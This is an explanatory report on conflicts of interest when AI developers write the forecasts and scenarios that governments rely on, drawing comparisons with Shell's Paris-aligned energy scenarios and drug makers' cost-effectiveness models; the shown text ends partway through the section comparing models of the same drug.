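# Conflicts of interest when AI developers write the forecasts and scenarios that governments plan around

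## Forecasts, scenarios and conflicts of interest

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also publish forecasts of when machines will match human abilities, plans for what they will build, and scenarios for how criminals or hostile states might misuse AI and how the economy might change. Governments draw on these documents when they set budgets, write safety laws and plan for power stations or unemployment. This is awkward for officials because the developers know a good deal about the technology that nobody else knows, but also gain or lose money depending on what governments conclude.

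This kind of conflict of interest is older than AI. The oil company Shell has long published energy scenarios, and drug makers supply cost models to the health agencies that decide whether to buy their medicines.

### Kinds of statement about the future

Climate researchers distinguish forecasts from scenarios, though in everyday speech the two words are almost interchangeable. In *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, treats a description of the future as a forecast once someone labels it "most likely". A scenario is one of several coherent and plausible descriptions, and the scenarios in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) have no likelihoods attached. Debates about AI need three more terms.

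| Term | Meaning | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A statement of what will happen, with a date or a probability | "There is an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2028" |
| Scenario | A worked-out description of one possible future, without a claim that it will happen | Anthropic's two pictures of the United States and China in 2028 |
| Roadmap | A company's published targets for what it will build and when | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher |
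| Threat scenario | A description of how harm could come about, which helps officials decide what to guard against | A novice makes a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help |
| Baseline | The future that analysts assume if policy does not change, and against which they compare options | Employment in 2035 if AI spreads and no government alters its tax or training policy |

The IPCC (2014) describes baseline scenarios as counterfactuals constructed to show what would happen without further policy, but readers can easily mistake them for predictions.

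The label also determines how far anyone can hold the author to account. Readers can check a dated forecast against what happened, but they can't prove a scenario wrong in the same way because its author never claimed that it would come true. A vivid scenario may still influence readers as much as a forecast would. Roadmaps are harder to judge than forecasts because the company controls part of the outcome, so a missed target may mean that it misjudged the technology or that it changed its plans.

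### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition used here comes from a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, on the ties between doctors, researchers and the companies that make drugs and devices. Its second chapter, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. In medicine the primary interest is the patient's welfare, sound research or good teaching. The secondary interest is often money, but it can be promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, though the Academies do not consider it necessarily more corrupting than other secondary interests.

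This definition needs some adjustment to apply to AI. Doctors have accepted a duty to put patients first, but a company has accepted no comparable duty to the officials who read its forecasts, and its managers answer to its owners. The primary interest to protect is the officials' interest in getting the author's best estimate. The secondary interest is whatever the developer gains if officials believe the document, such as a contract, a subsidy, a less strict law or a higher valuation.

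A conflict of interest is a feature of an author's situation. It implies nothing about their character and can exist without bias, error or dishonesty. Bias is a systematic lean in the results, and an enthusiast who owns no shares can be heavily biased. Honest forecasters with nothing at stake often make errors. Dishonesty means stating what one knows to be false. An interest can influence people without their knowledge, so a sincere denial is weak evidence that it had no effect. The National Academies treat cases where money has actually distorted a judgement as a different kind of offence, such as scientific misconduct.

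The Academies argue for considering an author's finances as well as the work itself, because many of the people affected cannot judge the work, and those who can may do so only after the damage has occurred. This is especially true of forecasts, because nobody can score a forecast for 2030 until 2030, and by then the government will have spent money based on it.

Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. The Academies assess the likelihood of undue influence by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the author's discretion. They assess the possible harm by what is at stake, how many people would be affected, and how accountable the author is. A developer's long-range forecast raises concern on several of these criteria because the sums are large, no standard method limits the author's discretion, and a national budget affects everyone in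 the country. These are strong reasons to check the forecast, but they do not show whether it is wrong.

### Steering a reader without a false statement

An author can lead readers to a particular conclusion without lying, by choosing the date, branches and baseline, by leaving things out of a document, or by withholding whole documents. Honest authors have to make the same choices, so a reader can seldom tell from the text alone whether the author's interests influenced them.

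The date matters because public programmes have a break-even point. Take a programme that costs 40 (in millions of euros, say). It saves 100 if human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, arrives by 2028, and it saves nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability of arrival by 2028, the expected gain is

100*p* − 40.

The programme breaks even at a probability of 40%, which is the cost divided by the saving. At 80% it gains 40 on average, and at 30% it loses 10. A developer's forecast of 80% could therefore be twice the true probability and the programme would still cover its cost. But a drop from 45% to 35%, which few listeners would notice in a speech, turns an average gain into an average loss. If the developer is also the supplier, it collects its fee either way, and taxpayers bear the loss if nothing happens in 2028.

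Officials can use the same arithmetic to work out what an audit is worth. Suppose they have a developer's estimate of 80% and an outsider's of 30%, and think each equally likely to be right. The average is 55%, so going ahead has an expected gain of 15. If an auditor could establish beforehand which estimate was right, officials would go ahead if it was the developer's, for an expected gain of 40, and hold back if it was the outsider's, for a gain of zero. The average gain would then be 20, so the audit is worth up to 5, an eighth of the cost of the programme.

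Branches are the alternative futures that an author presents to the reader. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described two to a US Senate subcommittee. A company could give people and institutions time to come to grips with AI, or it could build a very powerful system in secret and drop it "on the world all at once". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, calls this a false dichotomy because both branches assume that the technology will be built and widely used. Neither includes building less of it or building it more slowly. Given only those two branches, most people would pick the first, which is the one OpenAI said it was following.

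The same result can look good or bad depending on the baseline. Suppose a region has 100 jobs today and will have 95 after it adopts an AI system. The system eliminates five jobs if the total would otherwise have stayed at 100, but saves five if foreign competition would have cut it to 90. William Dally of the chip maker NVIDIA told the same subcommittee that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". If this is accepted as the baseline, limits on AI have drawbacks and hardly any benefits, because the technology spreads regardless.

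An author's omissions are harder to spot. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts who complained about such omissions. One pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, at a time when the industry norm was to release certain data. Another described companies sharing hand-picked examples of responsible use, partly to suggest that regulators had less need to step in.

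A company can mislead by choosing which reports to publish, even if each one is accurate. Suppose it runs ten studies of its product's effect on jobs and releases only the four flattering ones. Those four reports are true and may be complete and careful, but outsiders cannot correct for the other six because they do not know they exist. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that lists selective publishing of internal research among the ways AI companies skew findings.

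### Why governments listen anyway

Developers' forecasts and scenarios are still worth reading because developers have information that outsiders lack. They test models months before the public sees them, so they may know that a capability exists while outsiders are still arguing about whether it is possible. Their records of what customers use AI for are more detailed than any survey could be. They also know their own spending plans, which partly determine when new capabilities will arrive.

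Wei and colleagues, who study undue industry influence, call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and a view of what companies are doing. One of their interviewees recalled a congressional hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials with experience of fighting cybercrime. The witnesses offered helpful information, mixed with points that fitted the company's goals. In medicine, the National Academies likewise accept that a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery may, in exceptional cases, help design an early trial of it, because nobody else knows enough to run it safely. Safeguards must then reduce the risk.

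The argument from private information is strong for some questions and weak for others. A developer knows better than anyone what its next model can do and roughly when it will go on sale. It has no such advantage in predicting how fast hospitals will adopt the model, whether displaced clerks will find other work, or what the Chinese government will do. A single document often covers both sorts of question in the same confident tone, and readers who trust the developer on the first sort can easily come to trust it on the second. Outsiders are also least able to check the parts of a forecast that rest on private information.

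### Evidence of influence on decisions

To show that a company document changed a policy, a researcher would need to identify a decision, prove that the officials had used the document, and give some reason to think they would otherwise have decided differently. Research on AI policy has mostly looked at earlier stages of this process.

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can exert influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting (shaping what policymakers discuss and in what terms)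 came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and information management (withholding facts or releasing them selectively) in nine.

The study has no separate category for forecasts and scenarios, but they fit best under agenda-setting and information management. An expert at a technical research organisation called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments so often defer to it. For example, if three developers forecast similar dates for human-level AI, an official may treat them as three independent sources, although all three have the same kind of stake in the answer.

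The counts show how many interviewees thought a channel important, not how often it worked. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues do not claim that it was. Capture is also hard to diagnose when people disagree about the public interest, and the interviewees named 14 goals for regulation.

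Birhane and colleagues are much more alarmed and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They coded 100 news articles against a list of 27 mechanisms, including "hyping technologies" and "speculative studies", and counted 249 instances. The results varied widely with the source of the articles, as lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the 75 sampled from Reuters. Two people read each article separately. They agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 at first and settled the rest by discussion. The figures are best read as a record of what journalists report, and Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot be used to assess effects on regulation.

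Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through comments alone by burying them in technical material. The result does fit another concern, which also applies to forecasts. A business that cites little is asking officials to rely on its own standing, as is a developer that bases a forecast on unreleased data. The effect of the comments on regulators remains unknown, partly because many of the proposals have not yet led to any regulation.

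Lawmakers sometimes talk about the future as companies do. Leach analysed six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that senators repeated industry witnesses' claims, often without the caveats. Altman had said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also thought a pause in AI development would not happen, which Leach attributes to a belief that the technology is inevitable.

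However, a shared phrase does not show who introduced it. Leach compares Dally's genie metaphor with Senator Cory Booker's remark that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Both may have picked up a stock phrase.

People outside AI companies also present futures as inevitable. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-style texts, none by an AI developer. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that each text presents a future that is fixed unless readers adopt its author's remedy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, proposes an international halt. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance faster, proposes free markets, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harm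 to marginalised communities, proposes grassroots resistance.

Saying that an outcome is "fixed unless" something changes is a weaker claim than saying it is "fixed", and a warning that offers a way out may be correct. Three texts chosen as representative also cannot show how common the pattern is. The comparison still suggests that narrow branching has sources other than a developer's commercial interest, including conviction. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in government policy, such as a 2023 US executive order that used the amount of computing power behind a model as a trigger for regulation. They add that it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and propose interviewing the people involved to find out.

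## Shell's energy scenarios and the Paris climate goals

Shell has been writing scenarios since about 1970, far longer than any AI developer. Outsiders have tested one of its main claims, that the world could follow one of Shell's scenarios and still meet the goals of the Paris Agreement. In that 2015 treaty, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

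### From managers to outside readers

Shell first developed its scenarios for its own executives. In *Sky* (2018), its first detailed scenario designed to meet the Paris goals, Shell says it had used scenarios for over 40 years to challenge managers' assumptions about the business, including by having them consider events that were "only remotely possible".

Greg Muttitt of Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, nonetheless ranks Shell's scenario team of the 1970s and 1980s among the best futurists in the world (*Shell Game*, 2018). In the late 1960s the team asked what would happen if Middle Eastern governments took a larger share of their oil wealth and pushed out companies like Shell, as those governments did in the 1970s. In the early 1980s it considered an oil price crash, which most of the industry thought impossible, and the price crashed in 1985 and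 1986. These two successes are weak evidence of skill because they were picked out afterwards, and a team that writes several scenarios at a time will often include one that resembles what happened. But Shell had good reason to want candid scenarios, because it would bear the losses if its managers were badly prepared.

For Mountains and Oceans, a pair of scenarios that Shell published in 2013, staff began by holding workshops to identify social and political trends that might shape the century, then turned them into two stories. In Mountains, established powers keep control and governments lead from the top, while in Oceans, power spreads out and markets lead. Modellers worked out the energy use that each story implied, and the team adjusted the stories and numbers until they were consistent. Warming was an output of this process, not a target set in advance, and it came to about 2.4°C by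 2100 in Mountains and 2.7°C in Oceans.

Shell had also written scenarios that stayed within 2°C, but it kept them for internal use. Its head of scenarios, Jeremy Bentham, said in 2015 that such futures had become "less plausible" and that publishing them might not be "helpful" (Evans, 2018, *Is Shell’s new climate scenario as ‘radical’ as it says?*, on the climate news site Carbon Brief). Bentham may well have been sincere, but Shell published selectively, so the public saw two scenarios that both exceeded 2°C and none of the lower-warming ones that Shell's managers had seen.

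In 2016, after governments signed the Paris Agreement, Shell sketched a way to keep global warming below 2°C. Carbon Brief's *Shell outlines below 2C climate change scenario* reported that the sketch's most important near-term change was for power stations to replace coal with natural gas, which Shell sells. Gas emits less carbon dioxide (CO2) than coal when burned, so the advice could be sound and still benefit Shell. Two years later, Shell developed the sketch into a scenario called Sky.

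By then several kinds of outsiders were reading the scenarios. Muttitt attributes Sky largely to pressure from shareholders, who wanted to know what climate policy would do to their investments. A task force led by Michael Bloomberg had recommended in 2017 that companies test their businesses against futures in which the world acts on climate change. The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C drew on a database of several hundred scenarios, one of them from Shell. Brecha, Ganti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Institutional decarbonization scenarios evaluated against the Paris Agreement 1.5 °C goal* that the IPCC's authors worked out the warming for the academic scenarios in the database, but institutions such as Shell assessed their own. They add that governments set national climate targets with direct or indirect guidance from sources they regard as authoritative, including private companies.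 As an example of this influence, they cite a court ruling against Shell.

### What Sky assumed

In Shell's Sky scenario, the world's energy system reaches net-zero CO2 emissions in 2070, meaning that it removes or stores as much CO2 as it releases. For the period up to about 2030, Shell started from existing equipment and policies and asked how fast they could change. After that, it worked backwards from the 2070 target.

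| Part of the energy system | Assumption in Sky |
|---|---|
| Oil | Demand peaks in the 2020s; production is still 50–60 million barrels a day in 2070 |
| Natural gas | Demand levels off by 2028 at about a quarter above its 2017 level and falls quickly after 2040 |
| Coal | Demand has already peaked by 2018; its share of primary energy falls from 25% in 2020 to about 6% in 2070 |
| Solar | Capacity grows 20% a year and passes 6,500 gigawatts by 2035; solar supplies over half of electricity in 2070 |
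| Carbon capture and storage | About 10,000 large facilities operate by 2070, against fewer than 50 in 2020 |
| Forests | Net deforestation ends by 2070; replanting an area nearly the size of Brazil is an optional extra |

In Sky, fossil fuels would still release about 15 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2070. To cancel this out, the scenario includes carbon capture at factories and power stations, carbon locked up in products such as plastics, and bioenergy with carbon capture. In the last of these, plants absorb CO2 as they grow, power stations burn them, and operators bury the resulting CO2 underground, which lowers the amount in the atmosphere. Together, these methods deal with a trillion tonnes of CO2 over the century. Sky also requires every government to put a price on carbon emissions by the late 2030s.

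Shell said that its scenarios described "what could be done" and were neither policy proposals nor forecasts. It called Sky "technologically, industrially, and economically possible". Evans noticed that this description left out politics, although Shell had described Mountains and Oceans as "socially, politically and technically feasible". In a legal notice at the back, Shell told investors not to rely on the scenario and said it had no immediate plans to move to a net-zero business over its investment horizon of 10 to 20 years. It did aim to halve its net carbon footprint by 2050, measured across its operations and its customers' use of its products, but only if society as a whole kept to the Paris goals.

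These disclaimers make it almost impossible to hold Shell to Sky as a prediction. They do not cover Shell's explicit claim, in the blog post *Meeting the goals of the Paris Agreement* (2018), that Sky on its own met the treaty's primary goal. That claim means that if the world emitted what Sky describes, warming would stay within a certain limit. Scientists can check this with a climate model whether or not the world ever follows that path.

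### Did Sky favour Shell?

Muttitt thought the scenario plainly served Shell's interests. In Sky, the world in 2050 still uses 88% as much oil as in 2018, 93% as much gas and 62% as much coal. It stays within the Paris limits only by relying on carbon removal technology that barely existed when the scenario was written. Muttitt also thought Sky useless as a test of Shell's business. The company had argued that it would produce its proven reserves within about 11.5 years, so only a faster change could cause it serious losses. Sky doesn't include such a change, since it assumes that the equipment already in place will keep the energy system much the same until 2030.

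Evans tested the accusation of bias by comparing Sky with 18 academic scenarios that keep warming to similar levels. Sky's oil use ranked tenth of the 19. Its gas use was above average until about 2040 and slightly below it afterwards, and its coal use stayed relatively high. Sky relied less on carbon capture than most of the others and had more solar power than any of them. Its emissions fell more slowly than most at first, but Evans judged the scenario "broadly consistent" with the academic work. *Shell in a low carbon world*, published by the Norwegian climate magazine Energi og Klima, made a similar comparison and found Sky "rather consistent" with other 2°C scenarios and "certainly not high on fossil fuels".

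These comparisons weaken part of Muttitt's case. If scenarios by university researchers with no commercial interest in oil also include decades of oil use and huge amounts of carbon removal, Shell's interests cannot fully explain why its scenarios do. Muttitt's doubts about removal technology may be justified, but they apply to nearly the whole field.

Total energy use in Sky, however, was at the very top of the academic range. It was also well above that in the below-2°C scenarios of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, and Statoil, the Norwegian oil company now called Equinor. High demand leaves more room for every fuel, including those Shell sells. David Hone, Shell's chief climate adviser, defended the figure to Evans by saying that people want more travel and more devices, and that scenarios which suppress this demand are not credible. Statoil's lower figure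 shows that an oil company need not assume high demand, but it also makes it harder to tell whether Shell's figure came from its interests or from its honest view of what people want.

The comparisons also don't answer the complaint about stress-testing, because a scenario can be typical of its field and still be an easy test for the company that wrote it. Bentham replied that Sky was "very challenging" for Shell because oil peaked in the mid-2020s and gas levelled off in the mid-2030s, both within the period the company was investing for. But oil demand in Sky falls slowly enough after its peak to stay at or above its 2018 level until 2040, and Bentham also said that Shell could "thrive" in such a world.

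### Testing the temperature claim

From the start, Shell could cite a climate assessment of Sky by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They ran the scenario's emissions through a climate model 400 times, varying how strongly the planet responds. *Meeting the Goals of the Paris Agreement* (Paltsev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2018) reported median warming of 1.75°C in 2100 and an 85% chance of staying below 2°C in the last decade of the century. Shell called this "independent expert analysis", which is a generous description, because one of the four authors, Martin Haigh, worked on Shell's scenarios team, and Shell gave the MIT programme $100,000 towards the cost. The MIT report properly declares this conflict of interest, disclosing both facts, and says that MIT is responsible for the conclusions.

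Brecha and colleagues had no such tie to Shell. They used the same method to test two scenarios from the IEA (its Sustainable Development Scenario and its Net Zero scenario), two from BP (Rapid and Net Zero), Equinor's Rebalance and Shell's Sky 1.5. Sky 1.5 was a 2021 update of Sky in which Shell claimed that warming could be back at 1.5°C by 2100. It kept Sky's energy demand and long-term fossil fuel use and added far more trees.

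The researchers first had to make the scenarios comparable, since most stopped at 2040 or 2050 and covered only some of the gases that affect the climate. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They adjusted each scenario's emissions to match the same historical record in 2010.
2. They extended the short scenarios to 2100 by holding their rank constant. If a scenario's emissions in 2050 were higher than those of 30% of the scenarios in the IPCC's database, they assumed it would stay at that rank every year until 2100. Shell's scenario already ran to 2100 and needed no extension.
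3. They estimated missing gases, such as methane, from the levels that usually accompany a given amount of CO2 in the IPCC's scenarios. Shell had published figures for all the major greenhouse gases, which none of the other institutions had done.
4. They ran the complete emissions through a simple climate model with 600 different settings, which yields a probability for each level of warming.

To test whether the second step was reliable, they cut the IPCC's own scenarios off at 2050, extended them by the same method and compared the results with the originals. For CO2 from energy and industry, the error was about a fifth of the error from using the average scenario.

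To pass the test for consistency with the Paris Agreement, a scenario had to meet three conditions. The chance of warming exceeding 1.5°C could never rise above 66%, and had to be no more than 50% in 2100. The chance of warming staying below 2°C throughout had to be close to 90%. Greenhouse gas emissions also had to reach net zero in the second half of the century.

| Scenario | Median peak warming | Highest chance of exceeding 1.5°C | Chance of exceeding 1.5°C in 2100 | Highest chance of exceeding 2°C | Passes |
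|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell Sky 1.5 | 1.81°C | 86% | 60% | 29% | No |
| Equinor Rebalance | 1.73°C | 78% | 64% | 23% | No |
| BP Rapid | 1.73°C | 78% | 61% | 23% | No |
| IEA Sustainable Development | 1.68°C | 73% | 55% | 19% | No |
| BP Net Zero | 1.65°C | 71% | 36% | 16% | No |
| IEA Net Zero | 1.56°C | 58% | 18% | 11% | Yes |

The article's text and results table give different figures for two of these results. Shell's peak comes in 2069 in the text and 2059 in the table. Peak warming in the IEA's Sustainable Development Scenario is 1.78°C in the text and 1.68°C in the table. The lower figure fits better, because the scenario's chance of exceeding 2°C is smaller than Equinor's or BP Rapid's. Neither discrepancy affects which scenarios passed.

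Warming in Shell's Sky 1.5 scenario was more likely than not to be above 1.5°C even in 2100, after decades of removing carbon, despite Shell's claim that the scenario was consistent with that limit. Final energy demand was about 50% higher than in the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios, and each unit of energy caused far more emissions. Equinor and Shell reported almost the same carbon budget (the total CO2 that the world can still emit), at 740 and 747 billion tonnes, but Equinor said that its scenario was consistent with warming well below 2°C, while Shell claimed 1.5°C.

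The other companies had mostly made weaker claims for their scenarios than Shell had. BP presented Rapid, and Equinor presented Rebalance, as consistent with the "well below 2°C" goal, so the finding that these scenarios miss 1.5°C does not refute what the companies said. Whether they keep warming "well below" 2°C depends on the probability required, which the treaty does not specify. BP's Net Zero scenario returned to about 1.5°C by 2100, as BP had claimed, but failed because warming rose too high before then.

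The IEA sells no oil, yet one of its two scenarios missed the same standard as the companies' four. Missing it is therefore not in itself a sign of a commercial motive, and six scenarios are too few to show whether companies miss it more often. The IEA's other scenario passed narrowly, with an 89% chance of staying below 2°C. It would have failed a strict 90% rule, and it would have fallen into a worse category under one alternative method of estimating the missing gases. Brecha and colleagues justify accepting a chance "close to 90%" by pointing out that the IPCC uses the same wording for its most ambitious group of scenarios.

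Their results do not suggest that the MIT researchers skewed their calculations in Shell's favour. They put the chance of Sky 1.5 staying below 2°C in 2100 at 83%, close to MIT's 85% for the original Sky. The comparison is rough because the two scenarios make different assumptions about forests and the teams used different models. At peak warming, however, Sky 1.5 had only a 71% chance of staying below 2°C. Shell's claim that Sky 1.5 met the 1.5°C goal referred to 2100, and that choice of date hid the decades of higher warming before it.

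### The 2023 revision

In 2023 Shell published two new scenarios. In Archipelagos, countries put secure energy supplies ahead of cutting emissions. In Sky 2050, countries come to see fossil fuels as a security risk and compete to replace them. In another analysis for Carbon Brief, *Shell admits 1.5C climate goal means immediate end to fossil fuel growth*, Gabbatiss (2023) found a large concession in Sky 2050. In the earlier Sky scenarios, oil production grew until the second half of the 2020s and gas production until about 2035. In Sky 2050, oil production never exceeds its 2022 level and gas production peaked in 2019. Shell did not draw attention to the change. Its spreadsheet gave figures only for every fifth year, so Carbon Brief had to read the annual values off the report's charts.

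Most of the difference came from energy demand, the assumption that had set Sky apart in 2018. Shell had insisted that growth in demand was almost unstoppable, but it now put demand in 2050 at 641 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), 23% below the 828 in Sky 1.5. Much of the reduction came from better insulated buildings and more use of electricity. Shell had shown that it could write a scenario with much lower demand, and that this made a faster decline in fossil fuels possible. This doesn't prove that the old figure was self-serving, because an energy crisis had since struck and governments had become keener on efficiency.

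Sky 2050 also assumes less new forest than Sky 1.5. The earlier scenario required 678 million hectares of new trees, more than the 673 million that a table in Shell's 2023 report gave as the technical maximum for the whole planet. Sky 2050 has 202 million hectares, about the area of Mexico. To replace the trees it removed from the scenario, Shell assumed machines that would pull CO2 straight from the air and use 13% of the world's energy in 2100. Shell commented that storing carbon underground suits the skills of the oil and gas industry.

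Shell also had to move the peak in coal production, from before 2018 in Sky to 2022 in Sky 2050.

Even the revised path, Sky 2050, cuts fossil fuels more slowly than other researchers' scenarios do. Its oil production falls by 2% and its gas production by 6% by 2030, while fossil fuel use falls by 15–30% in the IEA's 1.5°C scenario and comparable ones that the IPCC has assessed. Olivier Bois von Kursk of the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, pointed out that output from existing fields declines naturally, so companies would have to open new ones to keep production that high, which would suit Shell. Hone answered that Sky 2050 was the fastest route Shell could see. Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, told *The Times* that "cutting oil and gas production is not healthy", and the company was reconsidering its plan to reduce oil output.

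### The scenarios in court

In 2021 the Hague District Court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% from their 2019 level by 2030. The Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie had brought the case, and its demand covered the emissions of Shell's customers as well as the company's own. According to Brecha and colleagues, the court drew on scenarios from Shell and the IEA as well as the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways. They do not separate the influence of Shell's scenarios from that of the others, so their account does not show that the ruling would have been different without Shell's.

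Still, the case shows that a judge can cite a company's scenarios for purposes the company did not intend, even if it has told investors not to rely on them, as Shell had. A company that calls a transition "technologically, industrially, and economically possible" also gives its opponents grounds to argue that it could do more. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vaguer scenarios, or to keep the ambitious ones in-house, as Shell did before 2016.

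The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in 2024. It held that Shell has a duty of care to help limit climate change, but that the court could not impose a specific measure (*Milieudefensie komt met dagvaarding in tweede zaak tegen Shell*, a Dutch news report carried by Drimble). The judges were unable to agree on a percentage reduction, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Global scenarios are of limited help with this because they describe what the whole world might emit, and somebody still has to decide how much of the reduction falls to one company.

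Sawan argued that a court ruling would not reduce customers' overall demand for petrol, diesel and gas. This is an argument about the baseline, like the claim that AI development can no longer be stopped. If demand is fixed, a cut by Shell only moves sales to its competitors. Shell's scenarios presented demand in much the same way until 2023.

Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the case on 22 May 2026. The court is reviewing whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their reasoning. It will take no new evidence, so it will not reassess the scenarios. An independent adviser, the Advocate General, gives an opinion before the court rules. The Chambers legal guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026* estimates that the opinion will come in late 2026 or early 2027 and the judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Milieudefensie has also begun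 a second case, concerning 700 oil and gas fields that are not yet in production and in which it says Shell has a stake.

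## Drug makers' cost models and pandemic plans

Six energy scenarios are too few to show whether companies' forecasts are biased in their own favour, but there are thousands of company forecasts in medicine. In many countries, a drug maker that wants a health service or insurer to pay for a new medicine has to submit a forecast of the medicine's costs and benefits, and researchers have compared these forecasts with those of people who don't sell the drug. Governments have also taken advice from scientists with ties to drug makers when planning for influenza pandemics, which are much harder to forecast.

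### How a cost-effectiveness model works

A cost-effectiveness model projects what a treatment will cost and how much it will help patients over several years, often for the rest of their lives. Health economists measure the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. One year in perfect health is one QALY, and so are two years in a state that people value at half of perfect health. To judge a new drug, analysts divide its extra cost by its extra benefit:

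cost per QALY gained = (cost with the new drug − cost with current treatment) ÷ (QALYs with the new drug − QALYs with current treatment)

The health service or insurer can then compare the result with a threshold, the most it will normally pay for one more QALY. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which medicines the National Health Service (NHS) must fund. NICE (2025) gave its threshold range at the time as £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

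Suppose a drug costs $60,000 more than current treatment and adds 0.5 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). It costs $120,000 per QALY, so it fails a threshold of $100,000. But if the trial followed patients for only two years, the analyst has to assume how long the benefit lasts after that. With the same price and trial results, an analyst who assumes a longer-lasting benefit, worth 0.8 QALYs in total, gets $75,000 per QALY, and the drug passes.

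### Measuring sponsorship bias

*Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) is the largest comparison of company-funded and other studies. It covers 8,192 analyses published between 1976 and 2021, taken from a registry at Tufts University. Makers of drugs, medical devices or biotechnology had paid for all or part of 2,437 of them (29.7%). Xie and Zhou compared how often the two groups reported a cost per QALY below three common thresholds, after adjusting for disease, region, study design and other differences.

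| Threshold per QALY | Odds ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | What a 40% chance of passing becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.06 | 1.82 to 2.33 | 58% |
| $100,000 | 2.95 | 2.52 to 3.44 | 66% |
| $150,000 | 3.34 | 2.80 to 3.99 | 69% |

An odds ratio of 2.06 multiplies the odds of passing by 2.06, not the probability. A study with a 40% chance of passing has odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 2.06 gives odds of 1.37, which is a chance of 1.37 ÷ 2.37, or about 58%.

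The gap hardly changes at higher thresholds in the raw figures, although the odds ratios also make it appear to widen. Of the sponsored results, 78.1% were below $50,000, compared with 65.4% of the others, a difference of about 13 percentage points. At $150,000 the difference was about 12 points. The odds ratio is larger there because so few studies had results that high, 7.3% of the sponsored ones and 19.2% of the rest.

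For treatments that worked better than the alternative but cost more, the cost per QALY was 33% lower in sponsored studies than in other studies. At that rate, a drug estimated to cost $120,000 per QALY in other studies would be estimated at about $80,000 in a sponsored study, below the $100,000 threshold.

Sponsored studies were more likely than others to score above 5 on the registry's seven-point quality scale, and Xie and Zhou found the gap among studies that scored above 3. An official who relied on higher-scoring studies would therefore still have encountered it.

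Earlier researchers found the same pattern. *Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* (John-Baptiste and Bell, 2010) cites a review of single-drug studies from 2004 to 2009. About 95% of the 138 sponsored analyses in that review had favourable results, compared with half of the others.

Selective publication may mean the true gap is larger. About 70% of all published results were below $50,000 per QALY and only about 20% were above $100,000. Xie and Zhou take this as a sign that unfavourable analyses often go unpublished, and they say the problem has become worse among sponsored studies. This skew is weaker evidence than the comparison between sponsors, because it could also arise if researchers mostly study treatments they expect to be good value.

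### Comparing models of the same drug

Much of this could have an innocent explanation. Companies may pay for studies only of the drugs they expect to do well. A company can also price a drug to fall under the threshold, in which case the low figure is correct. Xie and Zhou could adjust for the type of disease but not for how good each drug was, so their data can't rule this out.

A better test is to have two teams model the same drug. NICE did this routinely in its early years, asking the maker for one model and commissioning another from a university group. Miners, Garau and Fidan (2005), in *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness*, were able to compare the results in 27 of NICE's first 62 appraisals. The maker's estimated cost per QALY was lower in 21 of these, the same in two and higher in four. If each side were equally likely to have the lower figure, a split this uneven would occur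 less than once in a thousand times. The makers' choice of which drugs to study cannot explain the difference, because both teams assessed the same drugs.

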